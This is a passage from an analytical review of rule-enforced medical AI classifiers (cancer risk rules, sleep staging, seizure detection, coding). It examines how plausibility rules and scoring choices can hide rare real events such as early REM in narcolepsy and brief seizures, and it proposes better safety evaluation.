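If the software recognises a POLE mutation, nothing in the tissue image can change the result. Dai and colleagues checked this by adding false signs of aggressive disease to the data of all 48 patients with the mutation, and no prediction changed. A constraint loss or a learned correction layer can't guarantee this.

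The software also records which rule it applied, which guideline passage the rule came from, and whether the molecular type came from a DNA test or an estimate. A learned layer leaves no such record, because the basis for changing a label is spread across its weights. Three cancer specialists who reviewed 20 cases gave the hard rules for POLE and p53 the highest score for trustworthiness.

Even a fixed rule can be implemented incorrectly. Both violations in EndoGov's results occurred because the software wrongly applied the exception for early tumours to patients with abnormal p53. The same two errors appeared with all three language models, which at least makes this kind of mistake easy to find and repair.

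### Missed markers, rule order and upkeep

An override can't act on a marker that the software has missed. Dai and colleagues audited 212 patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53. The software detected the marker in 201 patients and classified all of them correctly. It missed the marker in the other 11 and misclassified five of them.

In the second test, on 95 patients, all 17 classifications were correct where a hard rule applied. But the software did not detect abnormal p53 in 20 patients and misclassified 15 of them. Those 15 included 14 of the group's 27 high-risk patients, whom it placed in a lower class. The ordinary networks did far worse, with 21 to 31% accuracy, but the researchers hadn't adapted them to the new data, and labelling everyone low risk would have scored 54%.

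When no DNA result is available, EndoGov estimates the molecular type from RNA, which shows how active the genes are. Accuracy was 98.6% with DNA results and 85.2% with RNA estimates. Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to the poorer data, but by their own counts, the RNA group contained only patients with none of the three markers, who are the hardest to classify. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by not testing DNA.

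A false marker could be more dangerous than a missed one. If a laboratory wrongly reported a POLE mutation, the software would classify the patient as low risk regardless of the other evidence. The false markers in the main test all happened to lead to the right class, but Dai and colleagues warn against relying on that.

Rule order can cause errors even when every input is correct. In the published table, the POLE rule applies at any stage and outranks the rule for stage IVB, so a patient with a POLE mutation whose cancer had spread to distant organs would be classed as low risk. The 2021 European guideline behind the rules puts POLE-mutated cancers in the low-risk class only at stages I and II. The mismatch repair rule also outranks the stage rules, which would place some stage IV patients below high risk. But the paper's count of which rule decided each case doesn't include the mismatch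 repair rule, even though about 28 patients with mismatch repair deficiency went through the hard rules. The software may therefore have used a different order from the published one.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them current. One researcher translated the guidelines into EndoGov's rules and a second checked them against the original tables, but a planned review by three specialists hadn't taken place. The developers estimate that each guideline update would take three to five person-days, including tests and clinical approval, with no retraining of the networks. Until someone updates the rules, the software will keep applying the old guideline, and its violation rate will still look close to zero because it is measured against the same old rules.

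## Real events that plausibility rules remove

Every method of enforcing a domain rule can remove correct labels along with wrong ones. Removing correct labels matters most when a rule holds for nearly all patients and the exception is the sign a doctor is looking for.

Overall accuracy barely changes when a rule removes real but rare events. Suppose 100,000 people each have one night of 960 epochs, and 50 of them have narcolepsy, a rare disorder in which REM sleep can begin within minutes of falling asleep. A rule corrects one wrong epoch in each of the other recordings, but relabels 20 epochs of real, early REM in each of the 50. The software gains 99,950 correct labels and loses 1,000, so accuracy rises by a tenth of a percentage point, but 50 people lose the evidence for their diagnosis. Rare-event recall, the share of expert-marked rare events that remain in the final output, would be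 zero.

Gagnon and colleagues put the prevalence of narcolepsy at 20 to 50 per 100,000 people. Even at the higher figure, a random sample of 25 people has only about a 1% chance of including anyone with the disorder, so most test sets can't reveal the problem.

### Why early REM matters

Narcolepsy causes severe daytime sleepiness. People with type 1 also have cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle strength that laughter or another emotion often sets off. They have lost the brain cells that make hypocretin, a chemical that helps keep people awake. The most reliable test measures hypocretin in the spinal fluid, but it requires a needle in the lower back, so doctors usually rely on sleep recordings.

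To be tested for narcolepsy, a patient spends a night in the laboratory and then has four or five chances to nap the next day, two hours apart. According to Gagnon and colleagues, the usual criteria are that the patient falls asleep within eight minutes on average and has at least two sleep-onset REM periods (SOREMPs) across the night and the naps. If a plausibility rule in the software removes one SOREMP from a patient who has exactly two, the patient no longer meets the criteria. Delays of five to ten years before diagnosis are already common.

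The stage before REM is also informative. Of the 21 children with narcolepsy, 19 entered their first REM period from Wake or N1, but apparently none of the healthy children did. In the children's naps, every SOREMP followed Wake or N1. Gagnon and colleagues cite studies of adults which found that entry from these stages is more specific to type 1 narcolepsy and is associated with more severe disease.

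Zhu and colleagues' list of "impossible" transitions includes both Wake to REM and N1 to REM. Enforcing the list as a hard rule would have forced at least one wrong label at the start of the first REM period in all 19 children, and at every SOREMP in the naps.

The harm depends on how the decoder corrects the sequence. If it inserts a minute of N2 between Wake and REM, the direct entry into REM disappears, but the REM period still begins within 15 minutes of sleep onset and still counts as a SOREMP. If it relabels the whole REM period as Wake, the SOREMP disappears too.

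### A ban on REM in the first hour

A rule based on elapsed time is more destructive than one based on transitions. *Sleep Stage Classification During CPAP Therapy from CPAP-Airflow and Wearable Fingertip Signals* (Chen, Husain and colleagues, 2026) describes software with such a rule for people who use CPAP, a machine that treats sleep apnoea by holding the airway open with air pressure. One network analyses the airflow from the machine and another analyses signals from a fingertip sensor. The software averages their probabilities and then allows no REM sleep in the first 60 minutes of the recording.

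They justify the ban on early REM on the grounds that healthy adults usually take 90 to 120 minutes to reach REM. The ban improved accuracy only marginally in their internal validation, but they kept it to suppress false REM early in the night and to match "standard clinical expectations".

A SOREMP begins within 15 minutes of sleep onset, so the ban hides the start of any SOREMP in a patient who falls asleep during the first 45 minutes. In a nap test, each nap ends after 20 minutes if the patient hasn't slept, or 15 minutes after sleep begins, so it lasts at most about 35 minutes. If a laboratory ran this software on each nap separately, it would never detect a SOREMP.

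Chen and colleagues didn't design the software to diagnose narcolepsy, and the ban may be harmless for tracking sleep in a typical CPAP user. But people can have both sleep apnea and narcolepsy, and sleepiness that persists despite CPAP is one reason to look for narcolepsy. The study excluded people with several serious conditions, such as advanced heart failure and severe stroke, but not people with narcolepsy. However, the analysis included only 32 recordings, and probably none came from a patient with narcolepsy, so the results don't measure the risk.

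The ban may also remove normal REM. The patients had split-night studies, in which staff first confirm the apnoea and then start CPAP partway through the night. Chen and colleagues describe their CPAP recordings as about half the length of a standard study. REM made up nearly a quarter of the sleep in these recordings, and deep sleep averaged only nine minutes, which would fit the later part of a night. If the recordings began when CPAP did, the patients had already been in bed for hours, and REM within the next 60 minutes would be normal.

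A second step fills short gaps between stretches of REM, so that Wake doesn't appear inside a REM period. Some of those gaps will be network errors, but others will be real, brief awakenings.

### Tests on people with narcolepsy

No published study appears to have tested rule-constrained sleep staging on people with narcolepsy. Wang and colleagues had no narcolepsy patients in their datasets and call such groups the most important to test next.

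The closest evidence concerns retraining. In *Improving automatic sleep stage scoring for narcolepsy through fine-tuning*, Thrainsson, Zhang and colleagues started with a network trained on healthy people and on patients with insomnia or sleep apnoea. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.72 on a test group of 15 people with narcolepsy and 8 borderline cases. After further training on recordings from 76 other patients, including 7 with narcolepsy and 23 borderline cases, kappa rose to 0.75.

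That gain is modest, but it suggests that a network's probabilities are less reliable for these patients when its training data include few people like them. A soft rule makes this worse because it allows a rare transition only when the network is confident, and the network is likely to be least confident about the patients in whom the transition is real.

### How many rare transitions does StageGuard keep?

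Wang and colleagues measured StageGuard's recall of rare events in 25 people from the Sleep Heart Health Study, using U-Sleep as the base classifier. They varied the penalty weight λ used in training and tested the same settings on mice.

| λ | Rare-event recall, people | Violation rate, mice | Accuracy, mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (reference) | – | – |
| 0.1 | 95% | 2.1% | 91.8% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 1.1% | 92.0% |
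| 0.5 (default) | 91% | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 84% | 0.2% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.3% | 91.4% |

Increasing λ from 0.5 to 2 lowers recall by 19 points and doesn't reduce violations any further. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, which is less than its standard deviation across the mice. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the violation rate would have little warning of the drop in recall.

The paper presents the 91% as the share of expert-marked rare transitions that StageGuard still recovers at its default setting. This can't be true of the final hypnograms. Here is the calculation for 25 nights of 960 epochs, or about 24,000 pairs of labels:

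| Source of the rate | Violation rate | Suspect transitions in 25 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, as stated in the paper | 2.1% | About 500 |
| Experts, as implied by the paper's transition table | 0.97% | About 230 |
| U-Sleep with StageGuard | 0.1% | About 24 |

If all 24 transitions in the output were real and in exactly the right place, recall would be about 10% using the lower expert rate and about 5% using the higher one. The 0.1% is rounded, but even at 0.15%, recall could be at most 15%. To keep 91% of the real events, the output would need a violation rate of at least 0.9%.

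The mouse data support the same conclusion. StageGuard's output has REM after 0.1% of Wake epochs, compared with 0.3% in the experts' labels, and non-REM after 0.5% of REM epochs, compared with 1.8%. StageGuard can therefore have kept no more than about a third of either type of transition.

It is unclear what the 91% measures. The value for λ = 0 is 100%, but no sleep-staging network finds every rare transition, so the percentages are probably relative to what U-Sleep found without the penalty. In that case, U-Sleep alone must have found no more than about 11% of the real events, or 91% of those it found would not fit into an output with 0.1% violations. Wang and colleagues may instead have measured recall before the decoder ran, or counted an event as recovered if the output contained a similar one nearby. On any of these readings, a doctor cannot tell from the 91% what share of real events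 is left on the hypnogram.

Wang and colleagues argue that because their rule is soft, rare transitions stay "recoverable" when the evidence for them is overwhelming. By the earlier estimates, the classifier could realistically recover a long, clear passage from Wake into REM, but hardly ever a single epoch of Wake within REM.

They also advise against relying on the default settings for several groups:

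- people with narcolepsy or SOREMPs
- people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who physically act out their dreams
- newborns and children
- people whose sleep is severely fragmented, for example by severe apnoea with frequent arousals

For these groups, and whenever the diagnosis depends on rare transitions or short periods of sleep or waking, they recommend the unconstrained network as the reference and describe StageGuard as optional.

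This advice is sensible for a research study of people who already have a diagnosis. It is harder to follow in a sleep laboratory, where many patients come to find out whether they belong to one of these groups. The mistake won't show up in overall accuracy either, which StageGuard raised from 78.4% to 80.6% in the five people with moderate or severe apnoea, a slightly larger gain than in people without apnoea.

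### Minimum durations and brief seizures

Seizure detectors often discard short detections because a few seconds of chewing or a loose electrode can resemble a seizure. Developers often set the minimum at ten seconds, according to de Rooij and Hunyadi (2025) in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection*. Their detector, for electrodes worn behind the ear, classifies two-second segments that start one second apart and reports a seizure only if at least 8 of 10 consecutive segments are positive. Eight consecutive segments span nine seconds, so the detector will usually miss a much shorter seizure, even if it classifies every segment of it correctly.

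The rule also makes somewhat longer seizures harder to detect. Suppose the classifier recognises each seizure segment with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. An 11-second seizure contains exactly ten whole segments, and the chance that at least eight are positive is 38%. A 50-second seizure contains 49 segments, which include four separate runs of ten. The chance that at least one of these runs passes is 85%, and overlapping runs raise it further. The same classifier and the same rule therefore give very different results for short and long seizures. (Real errors cluster together, so the actual figures would differ.)

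de Rooij and Hunyadi's data can't show how many brief seizures the rule removes. The seizures lasted between 11 and 695 seconds, and the labels used in the study gave each one a duration of at least ten seconds. As with the embryo labels that could never show a falling cell count, the test contains no exceptions to the rule.

*A Foundation Model with Multi-Variate Parallel Attention to Generate Neuronal Activity* (Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter rule, used with a network for recordings from electrodes inside the skull. The software merges detections within five minutes of each other, then removes any event that lasts less than 20 seconds or contains fewer than five positive responses. The network can give one positive response every five seconds. The rule would remove an isolated 15-second seizure but keep two that occur a few minutes apart, because they would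 be merged into one event.

For live use, Carzaniga and colleagues require only three positive seconds out of ten, so the software drops events shorter than three seconds. They consider this acceptable because neurologists often disagree about very short events. That is a reasonable defence of a three-second limit, but a much weaker defence of a 20-second limit.

The network's F1 score rose from 0.51 on the raw output to 0.59 after post-processing. The second score was calculated by counting merged detections as whole episodes, so the increase may not come only from discarding short events. It also doesn't show whether those events were false alarms or real seizures.

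### What the SzCORE challenge found

A much larger comparison includes shorter and longer seizures from patients the developers had never seen. In *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2026) report the results of the 2025 SzCORE challenge, which tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three specialists had marked 398 seizures in the recordings. The algorithm with the highest F1 score averaged 37% sensitivity and 29% precision, with 1.34 false alarms a day.

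Short seizures were harder to detect. Seizures found by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those found by more than three-quarters. Dan and colleagues suggest that brief seizures are often shorter than the algorithms' input windows, the stretches of signal analysed at one time, which ranged from 1 to 600 seconds. A 48-second seizure occupies 8% of a 600-second window.

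But 13 of the 17 designs with a stated window length used windows of 25 seconds or less, so a 48-second seizure could fill at least one whole window. Window length may explain some of the misses, but probably not most.

Minimum-duration rules don't obviously explain the gap either. A fully detected 48-second seizure passes both a 10-second and a 20-second rule. The rules could still remove a seizure that the network detected only in part. For example, if it detected only 15 seconds, the 20-second rule would remove the seizure.

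The scoring method also makes long seizures more likely to be counted as detected. A detection counts if it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it. That period lasts 208 seconds for a 118-second seizure and 138 seconds for a 48-second one. One algorithm raised 290 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes, so its alarms would have overlapped many of these periods by chance, and the longer ones more often.

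The challenge compared complete algorithms, only some of which discarded short events, so its results can't separate these causes. A better test would run each algorithm with and without its minimum-duration rule, keep the input window the same, and compare sensitivity for seizures of different lengths. A second set of runs could vary the window and keep the rule fixed.

### Rules for particular groups of patients

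The most direct remedy is to fit the rules to the patients. Wang and colleagues advise developers who apply StageGuard to an unusual group to rebuild the list of suspect transitions from expert-scored recordings, choose minimum durations from the observed lengths of each stage, and test several values of λ. A laboratory that doesn't yet know a patient's diagnosis could base the settings on the reason for the visit, for example by switching off any rule against early REM for everyone referred for unexplained sleepiness. The break-even calculation given earlier supports this, because a rule can go from helpful to harmful as exceptions become more common.

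Loosening a rule may reduce accuracy only slightly, but it lets errors back in. Wang and colleagues weakened the decoder's penalty on Wake-to-REM transitions in mice by raising its multiplier from 0.001 to 0.1. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.8%, a difference well within the variation between animals, while the violation rate rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. The experts' labels imply a true rate of only about 0.7%, so most of the added transitions must have been false.

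A laboratory can estimate the harm by multiplying the number of patients, the share who have the rare event, and the share of those patients whose events the software removes. If 1,000 sleepy patients visit in a year, 10% of them have SOREMPs, and the software removes the SOREMPs in one out of ten of those affected, then ten patients a year lose a diagnostic sign.

Measuring the last of these three numbers requires testing the software on patients who have the event. To show with 95% confidence that the software keeps the event in at least 90% of such patients, developers need to test 29 of them and find that it keeps the event in every one, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the event is as rare as narcolepsy, a random sample would need roughly 58,000 to 145,000 people to include 29 such patients, so developers have to recruit them deliberately rather than rely on a large general dataset.

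### Exempting short awakenings

Developers can also exempt a particular kind of event from a rule, as Mikkelsen and colleagues did when they left Wake epochs out of their smoothing.

There is little evidence for this exemption. Mikkelsen and colleagues tested their software on 15 healthy volunteers who spent 12 hours in bed, a schedule meant to produce plenty of wakefulness. They report that the whole procedure performed about as well as other ways of using neighbouring epochs, but they don't compare smoothing with and without the exemption. The exemption also preserves some false awakenings, because the software labels an epoch Wake if all of it is too noisy to analyse, on the assumption that the person was moving.

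The same software could also hide a SOREMP, because it requires five minutes of unbroken sleep before it accepts sleep onset. If a patient dozes off, enters REM for three minutes and wakes again, the final hypnogram would show the patient as awake throughout. Preserving this episode would require an exemption for early REM, since one for Wake would not help.

### Keeping the raw output

The safest remedy is to keep the original probabilities and show them beside the corrected labels, so that the correction can clean up the hypnogram without erasing evidence of real events. This takes little storage, because a night of 960 epochs with five stages produces only 4,800 probabilities.

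These probabilities can help with diagnosis. In *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy*, Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues (2018) trained networks to produce a "hypnodensity" graph, which shows the probability of every stage in each epoch. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Automation of Standard Diagnostics in Sleep Medicine*, their system combined features of this graph with standard signs such as SOREMPs and REM latency. It detected type 1 narcolepsy with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity in patients already likely to have the disorder.

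The result doesn't show how much worse the system would have done with constrained labels. But reducing an epoch scored as 45% Wake and 40% REM to the label "Wake" discards information, and a patient who moves unsteadily between the two states may produce many such epochs.

Wang and colleagues say trained scorers should review StageGuard's output before anyone uses it for clinical decisions. But a scorer who sees only the finished hypnogram has no reason to look for a SOREMP that the software has removed. A display could mark each changed epoch and give the reason, for example "REM at minute 12, changed to Wake by the 60-minute rule", so that the scorer can check the original signal there.

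## Whether fewer violations make decisions safer

An answer can break no rule and still be wrong, but some researchers treat the absence of rule violations as safety. For example, Abdullah and colleagues rate their medical language model with a "Clinical Safety Score", the share of answers in which their scoring system finds no violation.

Anyone who argues that enforcing a rule makes decisions safer relies on five premises:

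1. The rule holds for this patient.
2. The violation signals an error.
3. The correction picks the right label.
4. The error would have changed a decision.
5. Users lose no useful warning when the software hides the violation.

Even if each of the five premises held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases.

### Most violations are errors, in most patients

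If both of a network's labels in a violation are correct, the expert's labels must contain the same violation, so the experts' violation rate limits how many of the network's violations can be correctly labeled. In the data from Wang and colleagues, U-Sleep's violation rate was 3.8% in mice and 3.6% in people, while the transition tables imply expert rates of about 0.7% and 1%. At least 82% of U-Sleep's violations in mice and 73% in people must therefore contain a wrong label. If the expert rate is instead 2.1%, as the paper states, these minimums fall to 45% and 42%.

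These are averages over people without narcolepsy. In a patient whose naps begin with REM, the rule doesn't hold and violating it isn't an error, so the first two premises are both false.

### Valid but wrong

Removing a violation is useful only if the new label is better. Like the training penalty alone, the full StageGuard system removed far more violations (about 780 per mouse recording) than it added correct labels (a net gain of about 130). That gain could come from 130 corrections and no new errors, or from 1,000 corrections and 870 new errors, and Wang and colleagues don't report which.

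In medical coding, an output can be valid without being correct. Hospitals translate patients' notes into codes from the International Classification of Diseases, mainly for billing and statistics. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) describes software in which a language model proposes codes and a filter rejects any that aren't in the official codebook. Further checks cover supporting evidence, negations such as "no sign of", past conditions and codes that exclude each other. On 5,000 hospital notes, all the assigned codes were valid, but 12% were for conditions that the reference labels did not include.

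The exact figures are unreliable. The share of correct codes is 92% in the abstract but 88% in the tables. For GPT-4, the tables list 92% of codes as correct and 9% as nonexistent, which adds up to more than 100%. Removing the negation check supposedly raised the share of invalid codes from 0 to 8%, although the codebook filter alone should have kept it at zero. Some of the 12% of codes counted as wrong may also reflect mistakes in the reference labels, which came from an older edition of the classification. Where the conversion between editions was exact, 7% of the codes were wrong. Still, the main point doesn't depend on these numbers, because checking a code against a codebook can't establish whether the patient has the disease.

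Abdullah and colleagues also tested a system that checked each answer against fixed drug and laboratory rules and rewrote failing answers up to three times. Physicians still found physiologically impossible statements in 9.8% of its answers, compared with 5.1% of the new model's. If the list of rules is incomplete, passing it doesn't guarantee that an answer is even plausible.

### Sleep measures that doctors use

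The best evidence for rule enforcement is that StageGuard makes the summary figures in a sleep report more accurate. The table gives the average error measured against expert scoring, first without StageGuard and then with it. The network was U-Sleep for the mice and SleepTransformer for the people.

| Measure | 16 mice | 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| REM latency | 21.3 → 8.7 minutes | 26.1 → 10.4 minutes |
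| Total sleep time | 18.4 → 7.2 minutes | 22.7 → 9.1 minutes |
| Number of awakenings | 15.1 → 3.2 | 12.4 → 3.8 |

REM latency estimates may have improved because the decoder removes isolated false REM epochs, one of which can ruin the estimate if it falls early in the night. Keeping such an epoch would require a REM period that is too short and a penalized transition back to non-REM sleep. Consistent with this, weakening only the penalty on REM to non-REM transitions raised the REM latency error in mice from 8.7 to 12.8 minutes.

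Wang and colleagues stress that they didn't directly optimise any of these measures. That is fair for REM latency, but less so for awakenings, since minimum durations and penalties on changing stage directly limit how many awakenings can appear. The count can also be correct when individual awakenings are wrong. If the software erases five real awakenings and leaves five false ones, the error in the count is zero.

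It is unclear whether the gains would change a diagnosis. If a patient's REM begins after 90 minutes, neither an error of 26 minutes nor one of 10 would bring the estimate near the 15-minute limit for a SOREMP, a sign of narcolepsy. If REM begins after 12 minutes, even the average error of 10.4 minutes could push the estimate past that limit. Wang and colleagues don't report how many people crossed a diagnostic limit. They also had only one set of expert labels for each recording, so some of the gains may come from matching one scorer's habits more closely.

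Adding StageGuard to U-Sleep also brought differences between groups closer to those in the expert labels. In the expert labels, people with moderate or severe sleep apnoea slept 25 minutes less than people without it. This difference was 15 minutes with U-Sleep alone and 22 with StageGuard added. The difference in REM latency between people aged 40 to 55 and those over 70 was 12 minutes in the expert labels, 3 with U-Sleep alone and 9 with StageGuard added.

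These groups were very small; the apnoea comparison involved 5 people with the condition and 12 without. Its effect size of 0.9 has a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to 2.0, so even the expert difference could be due to chance. The result is encouraging for researchers who compare groups, but it isn't evidence about decisions for individual patients.

Stronger enforcement doesn't keep improving these measures. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the combined error in the human sleep measures from 7.8 to 9.3 and also lowered rare-event recall.

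### Which errors change treatment

Wrong software output can lead to wrong treatment. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

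However, atrial fibrillation is a common rhythm and the wrong mammogram ratings were ordinary categories, so a general plausibility rule would probably have let all of these errors through. Clinicians may be more likely to notice an impossible output than a believable one, although neither study tested this. If so, rules mostly remove errors that people would have caught anyway. They could also do harm by making the software look more reliable than it is.

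### How scoring can create the gain

A detector's score can improve because of how researchers count events. *SzCORE* (2024), a framework for testing seizure detectors, distinguishes sample-based scoring, which checks the label at each moment, from event-based scoring, which counts whole seizures and false alarms. Event-based scoring is closer to what doctors want to know, but it depends on how the software groups its detections.

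Suppose a detector finds all three seizures in a recording and also makes 12 false detections, two minutes apart. Its precision is 3/15, or 20%, and its F1 score is 0.33. If the software merges detections within five minutes of each other, as Carzaniga and colleagues do, the 12 false detections become one. Precision rises to 75% and F1 to 0.86, although the network hasn't changed. (Removing short segments had a similar effect on Kim's arrhythmia episode score.)

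A doctor who reviews the recording the next day benefits from a shorter list. But at the bedside, the software can't predict from the first false detection that 11 more will follow, so the nurse still hears an alarm.

Another problem is any-overlap scoring, which counts a seizure as detected if a detection overlaps any part of it. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, point out that a detector that always reports a seizure would have perfect event sensitivity. It could also have a very low false-alarm rate, because its output is one long event.

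SzCORE reduces this problem by splitting events longer than five minutes, so a detector that reported a seizure for 24 hours would produce 288 events, nearly all of them false. But the rules for matching events are still generous. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which uses SzCORE-style scoring, explains that one detection can count for several seizures and that extra detections close to a seizure don't count as false alarms.

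Seizure prediction systems can have the same weakness. In *CG-MambaNet* (2026), an alarm starts when the estimated risk stays above a threshold for 30 seconds and ends when the risk stays below it for a minute. The alarm counts as correct if any part of it overlaps the period before a seizure, and the warning time runs from the start of the alarm. By these definitions, an alarm that began six hours before a seizure and never stopped would count as a correct prediction with six hours' warning. The paper says its results describe past recordings and aren't estimates of alarm rates in real use.

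### Late alarms and missed targets

A detector can find a seizure too late to help. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) tested four seizure detectors on recordings with realistic problems added, such as poor electrode contact and different filter settings. Some of these changes delayed detection by up to 62 seconds. A delay that long matters because doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency once it has lasted five minutes.

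The usual F1 score doesn't include this delay. SzCORE even accepts a detection that starts up to 60 seconds after the seizure has ended. Rules that wait for confirmation add to the delay. Carzaniga and colleagues estimate that their live rule adds three seconds, and the rule in *CG-MambaNet* requires 30 seconds.

The violation rate can also fall as a detector gets worse. In one of Mohammadi and Zarei's tests, noise from poor electrode contact reduced sensitivity from 57% to 6%. A detector that almost always reports "no seizure" has a violation rate close to zero, as does a sleep-staging program that labels the whole night N2.

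Alarm thresholds may not work as intended on new patients either. Dana and Ahmed (2026), in *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*, tried to predict seizures up to 35 minutes ahead. They chose each patient's threshold using only other patients' data, aiming for at most one false alarm per hour. An alarm required four positive results out of seven, and the software then issued no further alarms for 30 minutes.

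| Threshold | Seizures predicted | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on other patients | 74.2% | 1.24 |
| Chosen with the patient's own labels, to meet the target | 60.9% | 0.95 |

A hospital could achieve the first row's result in practice, with about 30 false alarms a day. The second row's result is impossible in practice because it requires knowing when the seizures will occur. Quoting 74.2% as the sensitivity at one false alarm per hour would therefore overstate performance by 13 points.

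The 30-minute silence also makes the system look better than it is. Dana and Ahmed calculate that random alarms at the same rate would have predicted 44.9% of seizures, but their formula allows random alarms to occur close together. If alarms must be at least 30 minutes apart, at most one can fall in the 30-minute prediction window, and the chance that one does is 1.24 × 0.5, or 62%. The system still did better than that, but by a much smaller margin. One patient had 2.01 false alarms per hour, about the most the silence allows, and an alarm that went off every half hour would also have predicted all of that patient's seizures.

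### Correcting, flagging or abstaining

When software finds a violation, it can silently correct the label, show the label with a warning, or show no label. This choice affects what clinicians do, even if the network is the same.

A silent correction looks like any other output. The mammogram experiment suggests that many readers will accept a wrong correction, and they won't know that the network's original output was different.

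Abstaining can itself affect clinicians' decisions, though it seems safer than giving a prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to make treatment decisions for written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician first worked without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see all of an AI model's predictions or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The table covers only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

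| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had.

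The study used online cases, so behaviour in practice may differ. Its design also favoured abstention, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A plausibility rule would miss many wrong predictions and withhold more of the correct ones. If sleep software left early REM epochs blank, for instance, a doctor might assume nothing important had happened there.

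*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports that hiding poor predictions can improve the combined performance of clinicians and AI, but it simulated the clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues warn that such simulations typically assume people respond to an abstention as if there were no AI, an assumption their own experiment contradicts.

The closest evidence on flagging comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors or pharmacists when an order breaks a rule. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of alerts that checked prescriptions against laboratory results. Inappropriate dosing was 49% with usual care and 33% with the alerts.

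Such alerts can also do harm. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions* cites a study in which a drug-interaction alert kept patients from getting urgent treatment on time, and *Black Box Warning* cites another in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall. The research is often weak. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 2 of the 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join. All these alerts checked decisions made by people, so the studies are only indirect evidence about flags on a classifier's output.

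Flagging still seems the best choice for a sleep report. At U-Sleep's violation rate in people, a scorer would have about 35 flagged transitions to check per night. At least 25 would contain an error, and the rest might be real events that a silent correction would have hidden. A nurse with several patients couldn't check that many flags on live alarms.

Disagreement with a second detector could also be a useful warning, even when an output satisfies the plausibility rules. In the SzCORE challenge, Dan and colleagues found that different algorithms mostly raised different false alarms, with fewer than a quarter of the algorithms agreeing on 91% of the false detections. Disagreement shouldn't lead to automatic deletion, though, because most algorithms also missed some real seizures.

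### No trial of rule enforcement itself

To test whether rules make decisions safer, researchers would have to give some clinicians a classifier's raw output and others the same output with rules applied, then compare their decisions and their patients' outcomes. None of the papers on rule-constrained classifiers discussed so far reports such a trial, though one may exist elsewhere. Kljajic and colleagues mention a clinical trial of automated seizure detection in newborns, but a trial of a complete detector can't isolate the effect of its rules.

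*Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* describes a study by Steele and colleagues in which prescribing software applied its rules in the background for 17 weeks without showing any alerts. After the researchers switched the alerts on, doctors ordered the relevant laboratory tests in 51% of cases, up from 39%. A sleep laboratory could likewise start by recording what its rules would change before any doctor sees the changes. A randomised comparison of raw, corrected and flagged output should follow, because other things can also change between two periods.

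### What a safety evaluation should report

The violation rate can only show that the software follows its rules. An evaluation of safety needs at least these results, with and without the rules:

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| Missed events | Sensitivity for each important type of event, including short and rare ones |
| False alarms | The rate on new patients, with a threshold chosen in advance, and how much it varies between patients |
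| Delay | The time from the start of an event to the alarm, including any waiting that the rule adds |
| Changed outputs | How many labels went from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from one wrong label to another |
| Subgroups | All of the above for patients likely to have real exceptions, with the number of patients in each group |

*Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) defines "relative accuracy" as the share of cases a clinical protocol gets right that a new model also gets right. Developers can adapt this measure to check the outputs a rule changes by putting the base classifier in place of the protocol. Suppose the base classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 epochs, and a rule corrects 30 errors but introduces 20 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but relative accuracy is 880/900, or 97.8%, because of the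 20 new errors.

Where possible, the evaluation should also test the decision that depends on the output. Clinical studies of newborns often use minutes of seizure per hour to decide when to start treatment. *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the software's hourly figures and the experts' consensus, not far below the 0.95 between human experts. But in identifying a peak of more than 13 minutes of seizure per hour, the software's sensitivity was only 79%, compared with 94% for the experts. Its specificity was 100%, compared with 92% for the experts, so its mistakes would leave babies untreated rather than cause unnecessary treatment.
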